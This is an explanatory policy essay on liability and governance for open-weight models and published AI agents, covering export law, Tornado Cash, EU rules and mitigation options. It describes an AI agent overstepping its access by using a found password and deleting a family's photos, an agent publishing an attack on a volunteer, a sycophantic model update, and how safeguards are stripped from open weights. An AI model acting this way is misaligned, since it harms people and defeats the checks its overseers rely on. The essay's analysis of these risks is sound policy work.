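Under current US export rules, software that anyone may download and pass on counts as "published" and generally needs no licence, though people who publish certain unusual kinds of encryption still have to email the government a link to it. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on exporting the weights of the most powerful models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the controls that May.

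A company that keeps its model private can thus face more restrictions than one that gives it away. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all its customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It could do this because it ran the models itself, whereas Z.ai could not have turned off GLM-5.3 once people had downloaded the weights.

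The main exception to the rule on published software concerns guns. In May 2013 Cody Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, posted files for printing a plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times before the State Department told him to take them down. The company sued, arguing that the files were speech. The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether they were, but in 2016 it refused to let the company repost them while the case continued, mainly because nobody could recall the files if the company later lost.

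After more lawsuits, the government changed the rules in 2020. If someone could feed a file directly into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or its main part, the file now needs a licence, even if its owner posts it online. A book that explains how to design the same gun doesn't need a licence. The rule therefore depends on how much work the recipient still has to do, and the same test would distinguish a paper about a software flaw from a finished agent that carries out attacks.

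New Jersey went further and made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who aren't licensed gun makers. Defense Distributed challenged the law, but a federal judge dismissed the case, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2026. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't automatically cover every piece of code. A court has to look at what the particular code communicates and to whom, and the company had not alleged enough about that.

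Programmers read published scaffolds to learn how they work, so most scaffolds would probably pass this test. Someone who distributed an attacking agent as a ready-to-run program with its source code hidden would have a weaker case. But even a printed gun does nothing until a person picks it up, so these cases leave open how courts should treat a program that keeps acting after its user has left.

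### Tornado Cash

The closest legal test so far involves Tornado Cash, a program that pools cryptocurrency deposits from many people, which makes it hard to tell whose money is whose when they withdraw it. It runs on Ethereum, a financial ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up the power to change or stop the core of the program. It has run ever since, and anyone can use it.

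In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use the program. US officials said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. A 1977 law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign people and organisations, but the judges held that the unchangeable part of Tornado Cash was not property, because nobody owned it or could stop others from using it. They accepted that the program helped criminals, but left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

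That decision was about the program, but prosecutors also charged the people who made it. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Roman Storm, one of the three founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors couldn't agree on two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions.

Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* describes the hearing on 9 April 2026 at which Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him. Failla asked the prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was itself a crime, and he said it wasn't. When she asked whether maintaining it was, he suggested it could be. "You were better off before you started talking," she told him. The prosecutors had stressed in a written argument that Storm not only wrote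 the program but also launched, maintained and updated it, and collected millions of dollars in fees while he knew that hackers under sanctions were using it.

Storm's lawyers replied that knowing about misuse doesn't prove an intention to help with it. They also argued that upholding the charges would make it a crime to publish decentralised software, in breach of the First Amendment. The hearing barely touched on this second argument, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. Failla did not rule that day. The prosecutors asked for a retrial on the other two charges in October, even though a senior Justice Department official had said after the verdict that writing code without bad intent is not a crime.

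A Dutch court was harsher with another of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, sentencing him in May 2024 to 64 months in prison for money laundering. He appealed. His defence was that the program ran by itself and he could not stop people from misusing it. The judges considered Tornado Cash a tool designed for criminals, and held him responsible because he and his partners had chosen to build it that way. The Fifth Circuit had treated the lack of control as a reason the sanctions law did not cover the program, while the Dutch court treated it as a choice for which the developers were responsible.

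Both views matter for agents, but agents differ from Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash follows fixed rules and moves money only when a user tells it to, so a person chose to launder every dollar. An agent needs a machine and usually a paid account, so a court can normally order somebody to stop it. An agent that nobody could turn off would be a harder case than Tornado Cash, because no user would have chosen the harm.

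Storm's case also suggests that what publishers do after publication exposes them to more legal risk than publishing does. This could discourage programmers from maintaining the agents they publish, even though maintenance helps them keep track of what the agents do and learn how people misuse them. Storm's fees distinguish him from an unpaid volunteer who only fixes flaws, but a cautious volunteer might still not want to become the test case.

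### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A published agent can come under both.

The Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, with three exceptions. The exemption doesn't cover prohibited uses, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm. It also excludes high-risk systems, which include those for choosing job applicants, assessing credit or running critical infrastructure. The third exception is for systems subject to transparency duties, such as the duty to let people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act takes effect in stages, with the high-risk duties among the last.

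Developers of open general-purpose models get a narrower exemption. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, they have to publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model, so a research-only licence doesn't qualify.

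They lose even this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though this last duty makes little sense when anyone can download the weights.

The rules on models don't apply to a volunteer who publishes only a scaffold, because she hasn't trained a model. The scaffold may not even be an AI system, since it can't decide anything until a user connects a model. If it is one, the exemption covers it as long as it is a general assistant not built for a high-risk job. Someone who uses the agent to screen job applicants can legally become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties.

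The transparency duties are the most likely to apply to a published agent. The matplotlib agent wrote to a volunteer and published an article about him, and an assistant that answers its owner's email also writes to people every day. The duties apply mainly to whoever places a system on the market or puts it into service. Placing a system on the market requires commercial activity, even if the product is free. It is less clear whether a hobbyist who uploads an agent to GitHub puts it into service.

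### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation. Victims have to rely on other laws, such as the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this too hard to prove, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both.

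Several of the directive's rules suit agents well. Judges must consider how a product's ability to learn after its release affects its safety. A manufacturer who can still update a product remains responsible for faults caused by its updates or by its failure to provide security updates. A manufacturer can't avoid liability just because an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

But the directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does asking for users' personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. If a company sells a product that contains a volunteer's code, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that code.

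Many published agents are hard to classify as commercial or noncommercial. A volunteer might give away the code but charge for a hosted version. OpenClaw is free, but its creator works for OpenAI. Courts will have to decide how much business activity around a free agent makes its release commercial.

The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Companies can't claim under it, and neither can someone who has lost only money or reputation. Scott Shambaugh could not have used it over the article about him, even if a company had sold the agent.

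### US policy on open weights

No U.S. federal law specifically regulates published agents or open weights. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to work with the government before releasing their most advanced models. The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

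The order is tougher on people who run agents. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or who uses agents to get data unlawfully for a criminal purpose (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The order creates no new crime, because prosecutors would use existing laws, but it puts the responsibility on whoever launches an agent.

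On 4 August officials told AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt from the testing scheme. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that this included Chinese models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would be submitted to the government, and that open models might have to be submitted too if they improved enough. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not plan to publish the details.

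The exemption covered GLM-5.3, which came out later that month. A scheme that tests closed models but not open ones leaves out the releases that nobody can reverse. But the US government couldn't make a Chinese company submit to a voluntary test, and an American developer that had to wait for approval might lose users to Chinese rivals.

Congress is more interested in promoting American open models than in restricting them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) was introduced in the House on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and a subcommittee approved it five days later. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a statement from the sponsor's office, says the bill would require the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from using American open models and help remove those obstacles.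 The department would also have to assess models from adversary countries for security flaws, censorship, weak safeguards and any help they give with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, then publish a comparison with American models.

The bill defines a qualified open model partly by who makes it, and excludes developers controlled by countries such as China. The summary does not cover agents or who pays when an open model causes harm.

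A broader draft, published in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, does mention autonomy. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors. Its catastrophic risks include a model acting without meaningful human oversight and causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The duties would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A volunteer who published an agent would have no duties under the draft, even if the agent was dangerous. The two representatives have since introduced the part on audits and transparency as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

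By November the administration's main concern was that American companies were using Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials were considering making companies disclose this publicly, but had not restricted the models. A congressional report that month recommended building up American alternatives. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, says the report was vague about the models' security risks. He thinks the greater risk is that American developers can't compete with Chinese models on price.

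### A volunteer, a stranger and a family's photographs

Suppose a volunteer publishes a general-purpose agent under an open-source licence and earns nothing from it. A stranger downloads it, connects it to a model that a company hosts, tells it to collect the names of possible customers for his business, and goes on holiday. The agent finds an old password online, uses it to get into a family's home server, and deletes their photographs to make room for its own files.

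| Law | The volunteer | The man who launched the agent |
|---|---|---|
| US computer-crime law | Very unlikely to be guilty | Guilty only if he intended the break-in |
| US negligence law | Possibly liable, but hard to prove | Probably liable |
| EU AI Act (fines only) | Probably exempt | Few duties for this use |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Exempt | Not liable, because he isn't the manufacturer |
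| Negligence law in European countries | Possibly liable | Probably liable |

Under American criminal law, the man's best defence is that he never meant the agent to enter anyone's computer. Morris couldn't make that argument, because he wrote his worm to enter other people's computers. If the man knew that the agent tended to use stolen passwords and launched it anyway, a prosecutor might argue that he intended the break-in. Courts have not settled how much an operator must know about an agent's likely methods to be criminally liable for its break-in.

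The family would do better to sue him for negligence, since he gave the agent access to the internet and then stopped watching it. He can't easily blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

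The California law applies to the volunteer too, but the family would first have to show that she owed them a duty of care. American courts have been reluctant to impose one on publishers. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher wasn't liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But the judges added that software might count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. The volunteer's agent both contains ideas and does things, so each side could cite the case.

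Her open-source licence probably disclaims all liability, but the family never agreed to it. They would have a stronger case if she had set the agent to act without asking permission, or had ignored reports that it used stolen passwords. If the man had removed a permission check she had built in, their case against her would be very weak.

In Europe, the new directive covers the kind of personal data the family lost, but it exempts the volunteer. The family could instead sue the company that supplied the model commercially. They would have to argue that a model that deletes strangers' files is defective, and the company would answer that the scaffold gave the model the means to delete them and failed to stop it. No court has decided how to divide a fault between a model and a scaffold. Otherwise, the family would have to prove carelessness under national law. The European Commission proposed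 a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

If the volunteer had sold the agent, she would not be exempt and the family would not have to prove that she was careless, even though the agent, the man's instructions and the damage were the same. Under the directive, whether she owes the family anything can depend on whether she made a business of the agent, not on how much it could do by itself.

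All of this assumes that the family can find the man. The operator of the matplotlib agent stayed anonymous and came forward only by choice. If the man also stayed anonymous, the family could still identify the volunteer, whose name is on the code, and the company, which has the man's account records. A court might order the company to name him. If he had run an open-weight model on his own machine, no such records would exist, and the volunteer might be the only person the family could sue.

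## What lies between full release and none?

The volunteer whose agent deleted a family's photographs had options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. She could have described the agent without releasing its code, let people use it on a machine she controlled, or published it with tighter limits on what it could do. People who train models have further options, a few of which still reduce harm after strangers have copies of the model.

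### Describing the work without handing it over

A researcher can publish what she learned and keep the code or weights to herself, as Eugene Spafford did with the Morris worm. Administrators could close the holes the worm had used, but anyone who wanted a similar worm still had to write one. Readers can't repeat work published this way, though the researcher can let another laboratory test the system in private.

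Withholding part of a work protects people only while that part is hard to rebuild. Models can now quickly and cheaply write exploits for some published flaws, as well as basic scaffolds. Withholding is still very useful when the missing part is expensive, like a trained model, or physical, like a virus sample. It doesn't help when the published description is itself the dangerous part.

### Releasing in steps

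Developers use staged release to find out whether people misuse a system and to give defenders a head start. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had felt confident enough to publish all of GPT-2 after seeing no significant misuse of the smaller versions. Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Project Glasswing, and Z.ai did so by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

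A developer that wants to learn about misuse should host the system during the early stages of release, because it can't see what people do with downloaded copies. A head start doesn't require monitoring anyone, but it has to last long enough for people to install fixes. It ends when somebody else publishes something as good, which the UK AI Security Institute estimates takes four to seven months in hacking.

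Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a longer sequence. The company, which published the open-weight model Inkling, would first give defenders hosted access to a more capable model. Vetted defenders could then train it further on the company's servers, and vetted researchers could study its inner workings. Next, the company would give the public monitored access, and it would release the weights last, if at all. The company admits that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify each step or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Until it does, a developer in a hurry could treat any month without incidents as enough evidence to take the next step.

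Staged release works better for launching an agent than for publishing one. An operator can let an agent read email for a month before letting it send any, and can take the permission back if something goes wrong.

### Keeping the system and letting people use it

Toby Shevlane coined the term "structured access" for letting people use an AI system through a service that limits what they can do with it and keeps them from copying or altering the system itself. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-3 in 2020. It said that a hosted release felt "inherently safer" because it could adjust access later, and that selling access would pay for its research. Structured access suits a company's finances as well as its safety policy, so outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

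A hosted system can be repaired for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss, which OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

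Krikorian (2026) objects in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Anthropic's chief executive fears were never customers. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which supports open models. His second claim is wrong in some important cases. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used Anthropic's own service, and OpenAI has worked with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5. CBS News reported that Anthropic also banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. But his objection gets stronger as open models improve, because a banned customer can switch to one.

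Users give up some privacy and independence for this protection. They have to send their data to the company, and its safeguards can block honest work, as Hugging Face's staff discovered. Researchers usually can't examine the model's internals.

Engineers have suggested ways for users to run part of a model themselves while the developer keeps control. The developer could divide the model between the user's computer and its own, tie it to particular hardware, or encrypt it so that it runs only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues report that current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while the largest open models have thousands of times as many. They think hardware locks would at best suit a few specialised uses.

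### Copies for vetted users

A developer can also check who applicants are and what they intend to do, then give those it approves a copy of the model. Özcan and colleagues want credentialed researchers to be able to download some powerful models this way. They compare this to dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share sensitive genetic and medical data with approved scientists who meet security standards.

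The comparison with UK Biobank supports checking people's credentials, but it gives less support for letting them download a model. Thousands of strangers might want a leaked model, far more than would have any use for a leaked medical record. Meta vetted the first users of LLaMA, but the weights were public within about a week. UK Biobank now generally has scientists analyse its data on its own platform. Özcan and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for models, a closed environment where researchers can experiment without getting the weights.

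Vetting also takes staff and leaves people out. A large company can easily show that it defends important software, but a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used library may have no employer to vouch for her. AI companies have so far decided for themselves who qualifies.

### Licence conditions

A licence that forbids harmful uses is easy to write. It can restrain a company that has a legal department and a reputation, but it won't stop an anonymous criminal or a foreign army. It also prevents the release from counting as open source.

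Owners can at least take legal action against people they can find, as Fortra did over Cobalt Strike. Researchers are developing methods that could help model owners do the same. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights alone which model someone adapted to make it. Others build hidden marks into the weights, but it is still difficult to make a mark both hard to remove and hard to notice.

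### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Most safeguards train a model not to use dangerous information it has learned. A developer can instead remove text containing that information before training, so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training text for models with about 7 billion parameters. They then measured how well the models resisted further training meant to teach them that material. UK AISI, which took part in the research, says that filtering was over ten times more effective than defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

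This is probably the most promising of the technical options, but it has several limits. In the same study, a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when it had a document containing the answers. This limit matters more for an agent, which can search for documents itself. An agent without this knowledge may be worse at finding and understanding the right documents, as a person would be, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

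Results also vary with the subject and the method. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to give lasting protection, but that filtering out rude text, for example, doesn't reliably keep a model polite. They consider it an open question whether filtering can remove knowledge of how to attack software without also removing knowledge of how to defend it. The example of GLM-5.3 suggests that the two are hard to separate, so filtering may help least against attacks on software, the danger that has caused most of the recent alarm.

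A developer also has to decide what to filter before training begins, and may have to retrain the model if it later finds that it removed too little.

### Weights built to resist alteration

Developers would like to publish weights that people can adapt for ordinary purposes but can't easily make dangerous. Ideally, removing the safeguards would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

Nobody is close to this. Developers of such defences often report that their methods withstand hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and the longer-lasting ones tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the limit at a couple of hundred steps.

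Even a tenfold improvement may matter little in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They don't know whether attackers would struggle to get the right training data, which could be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

A recent preprint found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. This account is third-hand, but it agrees with the other evidence.

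A mathematical guarantee would be better than a list of attacks that have failed so far. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) measures resistance by the number of training steps an attacker needs:

τ = min{t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε}

Here θₜ is the model's weights after t steps, L is its average error on the attacker's task, E averages over any randomness in the training, and ε is the error at which the attack counts as successful. A guarantee would be a lower bound on τ that someone could calculate from the released model.

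Even if the guarantee is based on how little information about the dangerous data remains in the weights, a developer still has to attack its own model before release and see how long it resists. The usual measure of that information describes the whole random process of choosing data and training, not the particular weights it produced. Two models with equally little knowledge of a subject may also learn it at different speeds.

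Few developers do this. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines has since done the same for Inkling, and found that versions trained to comply with harmful requests were no more dangerous than existing open models.

The defence also has to stop the most capable person willing to share an altered model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers had deliberately trained to lack safeguards.

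### Measures meant for agents

Programmers already use cautious defaults, such as Auto-GPT's requests for approval and OpenClaw's limit on outside connections. These settings take little effort to add, and they prevent accidents because many people never change them. They don't stop someone who wants to do harm, and too many requests for approval will lead honest users to switch them off or stop reading them.

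Identifiers for agents are mostly a proposal. An operator would register an agent, and the agent would present a signed credential when it contacted a person or a website. If the agent did harm, the victim could complain to the credential's issuer, who would know the operator's name. The operator could otherwise stay anonymous. Scott Shambaugh could have used such a system to complain about the agent that wrote an article attacking him.

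An identifier is like a car's number plate, which is useful partly because the police stop cars without one. Criminals won't volunteer to identify their agents, so websites would have to turn away any agent without an identifier. But an agent using an ordinary account can look like a person, so to keep out unidentified agents reliably, a website would have to check its human users too. That would be a serious loss for people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

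Registries would help people choose an agent before they run it. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype registry to which publishers submit a standard description of an agent's abilities, permissions and required software. The registry links test results to the exact version tested. It also keeps a log, which people can add to but not rewrite, of whether each agent is active, out of date or revoked, and uses that status in searches. The paper reports only early results, on how well the registry helps people find a suitable agent. It also discusses related projects, including the Agent Name Service, which would work rather like the internet's domain name system, and the NANDA Index, which would carry signed statements of what an agent can and may do.

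A registry can warn new users about a bad agent but can't stop the copies already running. Phone makers can remotely disable a malicious app, but only because they control the phone's software. Removing software from a registry can also cause harm. In 2016 a programmer withdrew a tiny package called left-pad from npm, a registry of JavaScript software, and broke thousands of projects that relied on it.

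The companies that host agents and models can turn many of them off. Some already close accounts voluntarily, and service providers have helped shut down criminals' Cobalt Strike servers. A law could require hosting companies to verify customers, keep records and answer complaints quickly. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later.

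Such duties would help the family with the lost photographs find the man who launched the agent. But they would also give hosts a reason to shut down harmless agents as a precaution, and they wouldn't apply to anyone running an agent on their own hardware. More people will be able to run agents that way as small models improve.

The table shows where each option can still reduce harm after a release or launch. A dash means that the option doesn't apply.

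| Option | Status | Tools | Open weights | Published agents | Launched agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | Tried | No | No | No | – |
| Staged release | Tried | No | No | No | Yes, by withdrawing permissions |
| Structured access | Tried | Yes | – | If they use a hosted model | If they use a hosted model |
| Copies for vetted users | Tried | Not after a leak | Not after a leak | Not after a leak | – |
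| Licence conditions | Tried | Against people a court can reach | Against people a court can reach | Against people a court can reach | Against people a court can reach |
| Filtered training data | Tried, with mixed results | – | Yes, until somebody retrains the model | Less, if they can search | Less, if they can search |
| Tamper-resistant weights | Experimental | – | Briefly | Briefly | Little |
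| Cautious defaults | Tried | Until the user changes them | – | Until the user changes them | Until the operator changes them |
| Identifiers | Mostly proposed | – | Experimental marks in the weights | – | If websites insist on them |
| Registries | Tried for tools; prototypes for agents | Warn new users | Warn new users | Warn new users | No |
| Duties on hosts | Mostly proposed | Remove hosted copies | Remove hosted copies | Remove hosted copies | Stop hosted agents |

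### Tiers or openness by default?

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose combining several of these options into tiers. Most models could still be fully open. Models that crossed a defined danger threshold would be available only to approved users or in closed research environments. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. AI safety institutes and experts in fields such as biology would help set the thresholds.

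The best argument Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* is that each developer currently applies its own standards. They point out that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra tests, but DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, propose a similar system with three zones. Developers would publish models in the green zone, restrict or stage the release of those in the yellow zone, and suspend release in the red zone. The thresholds would be lower for open weights than for hosted models because nobody can add controls to weights once they are published. They would also depend on how well society can cope, so a model that is too risky to publish this year might be acceptable next year. The framework presents Z.ai's own release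 of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Anthropic's tests of that model's safeguards suggest that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own release.

The opposing position is that openness should be the default. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) would allow restrictions only where there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It accepts that governments might require outside tests before release. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what should happen when test results are inconclusive. The developer could publish under openness by default, but would have to wait or restrict access under the tiered proposal.

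One argument for openness is that outsiders can check a model. Thinking Machines says that researchers learned how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study open weights. But Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* argues that outsiders also need the training data to test or reproduce a developer's work. A company could let vetted researchers study the weights without publishing them, but if it chose the researchers, it could leave out its critics.

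Local control is harder to replace. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone, and can adapt the model to a language the developer ignored. It can also keep using the model whatever happens to the developer. Customers of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had no such protection in June 2026, when an export order led Anthropic to turn both models off for everyone.

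The broadest argument for open weights is that they limit companies' power. If people need advanced AI for most kinds of work and only a few companies have it, those companies can decide what it costs, what it may do and who may use it. AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which takes a neutral position, compares users to either free farmers or serfs. A company can't take back weights it has released, which is why they limit its power and also why a dangerous release is hard to deal with.

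But training a leading model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, and publishing the weights does not change that. Users permanently control a model whose weights they have, but the company may not publish its next one. Alibaba, for example, kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private. Open weights therefore protect people from losing the model they have more than from falling behind. The argument for independence from large companies also does little to justify publishing a particular attacking agent, because people can be independent without one.

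AI Frontiers also claimed in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That claim is out of date for hacking, given the espionage campaign discovered the next month and the tests of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. It may still be true for most published models. A sensible version of the tiered proposal would restrict very few of them, and AI Frontiers' objections would then apply mainly to models near the frontier.

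The tiered proposal's main weakness is that nobody can make every developer follow it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only determines who can get it easily. Even the American government's voluntary tests leave out open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for ending that exemption. Without broad agreement, tiers would mostly delay dangerous releases rather than prevent them.

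Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten releases raised the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent, the total would rise by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), even though each release looked acceptable on its own. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the cumulative effect periodically.

### Evidence that would favour one side

Evidence that attacks increased more than the existing trend would predict after powerful models became public would strengthen the case for tiers. Arora and colleagues used honeypots to study a similar question about software flaws. It would also help to know how many of the flaws that defenders repaired during a delay were later targeted by attackers. Anthropic and the other members of Project Glasswing could publish much of this information once the repairs are in place.

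Advocates of openness could look for cases where outsiders found dangerous faults in published weights that vetted testers had missed. They could also document companies using their control of closed models to shut out rivals or critics. Openness would have more support, even for fairly capable models, if evidence showed that attackers rarely benefit from a new open model because they lack the skill or already have something as good.

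If the gap between open and closed models shrank from months to weeks, withholding a model would give defenders very little time, and tiered access would hardly be worthwhile. If the gap grew to several years, withholding would protect people for much longer, but everyone who needed the best models would also depend on a few companies for that long.
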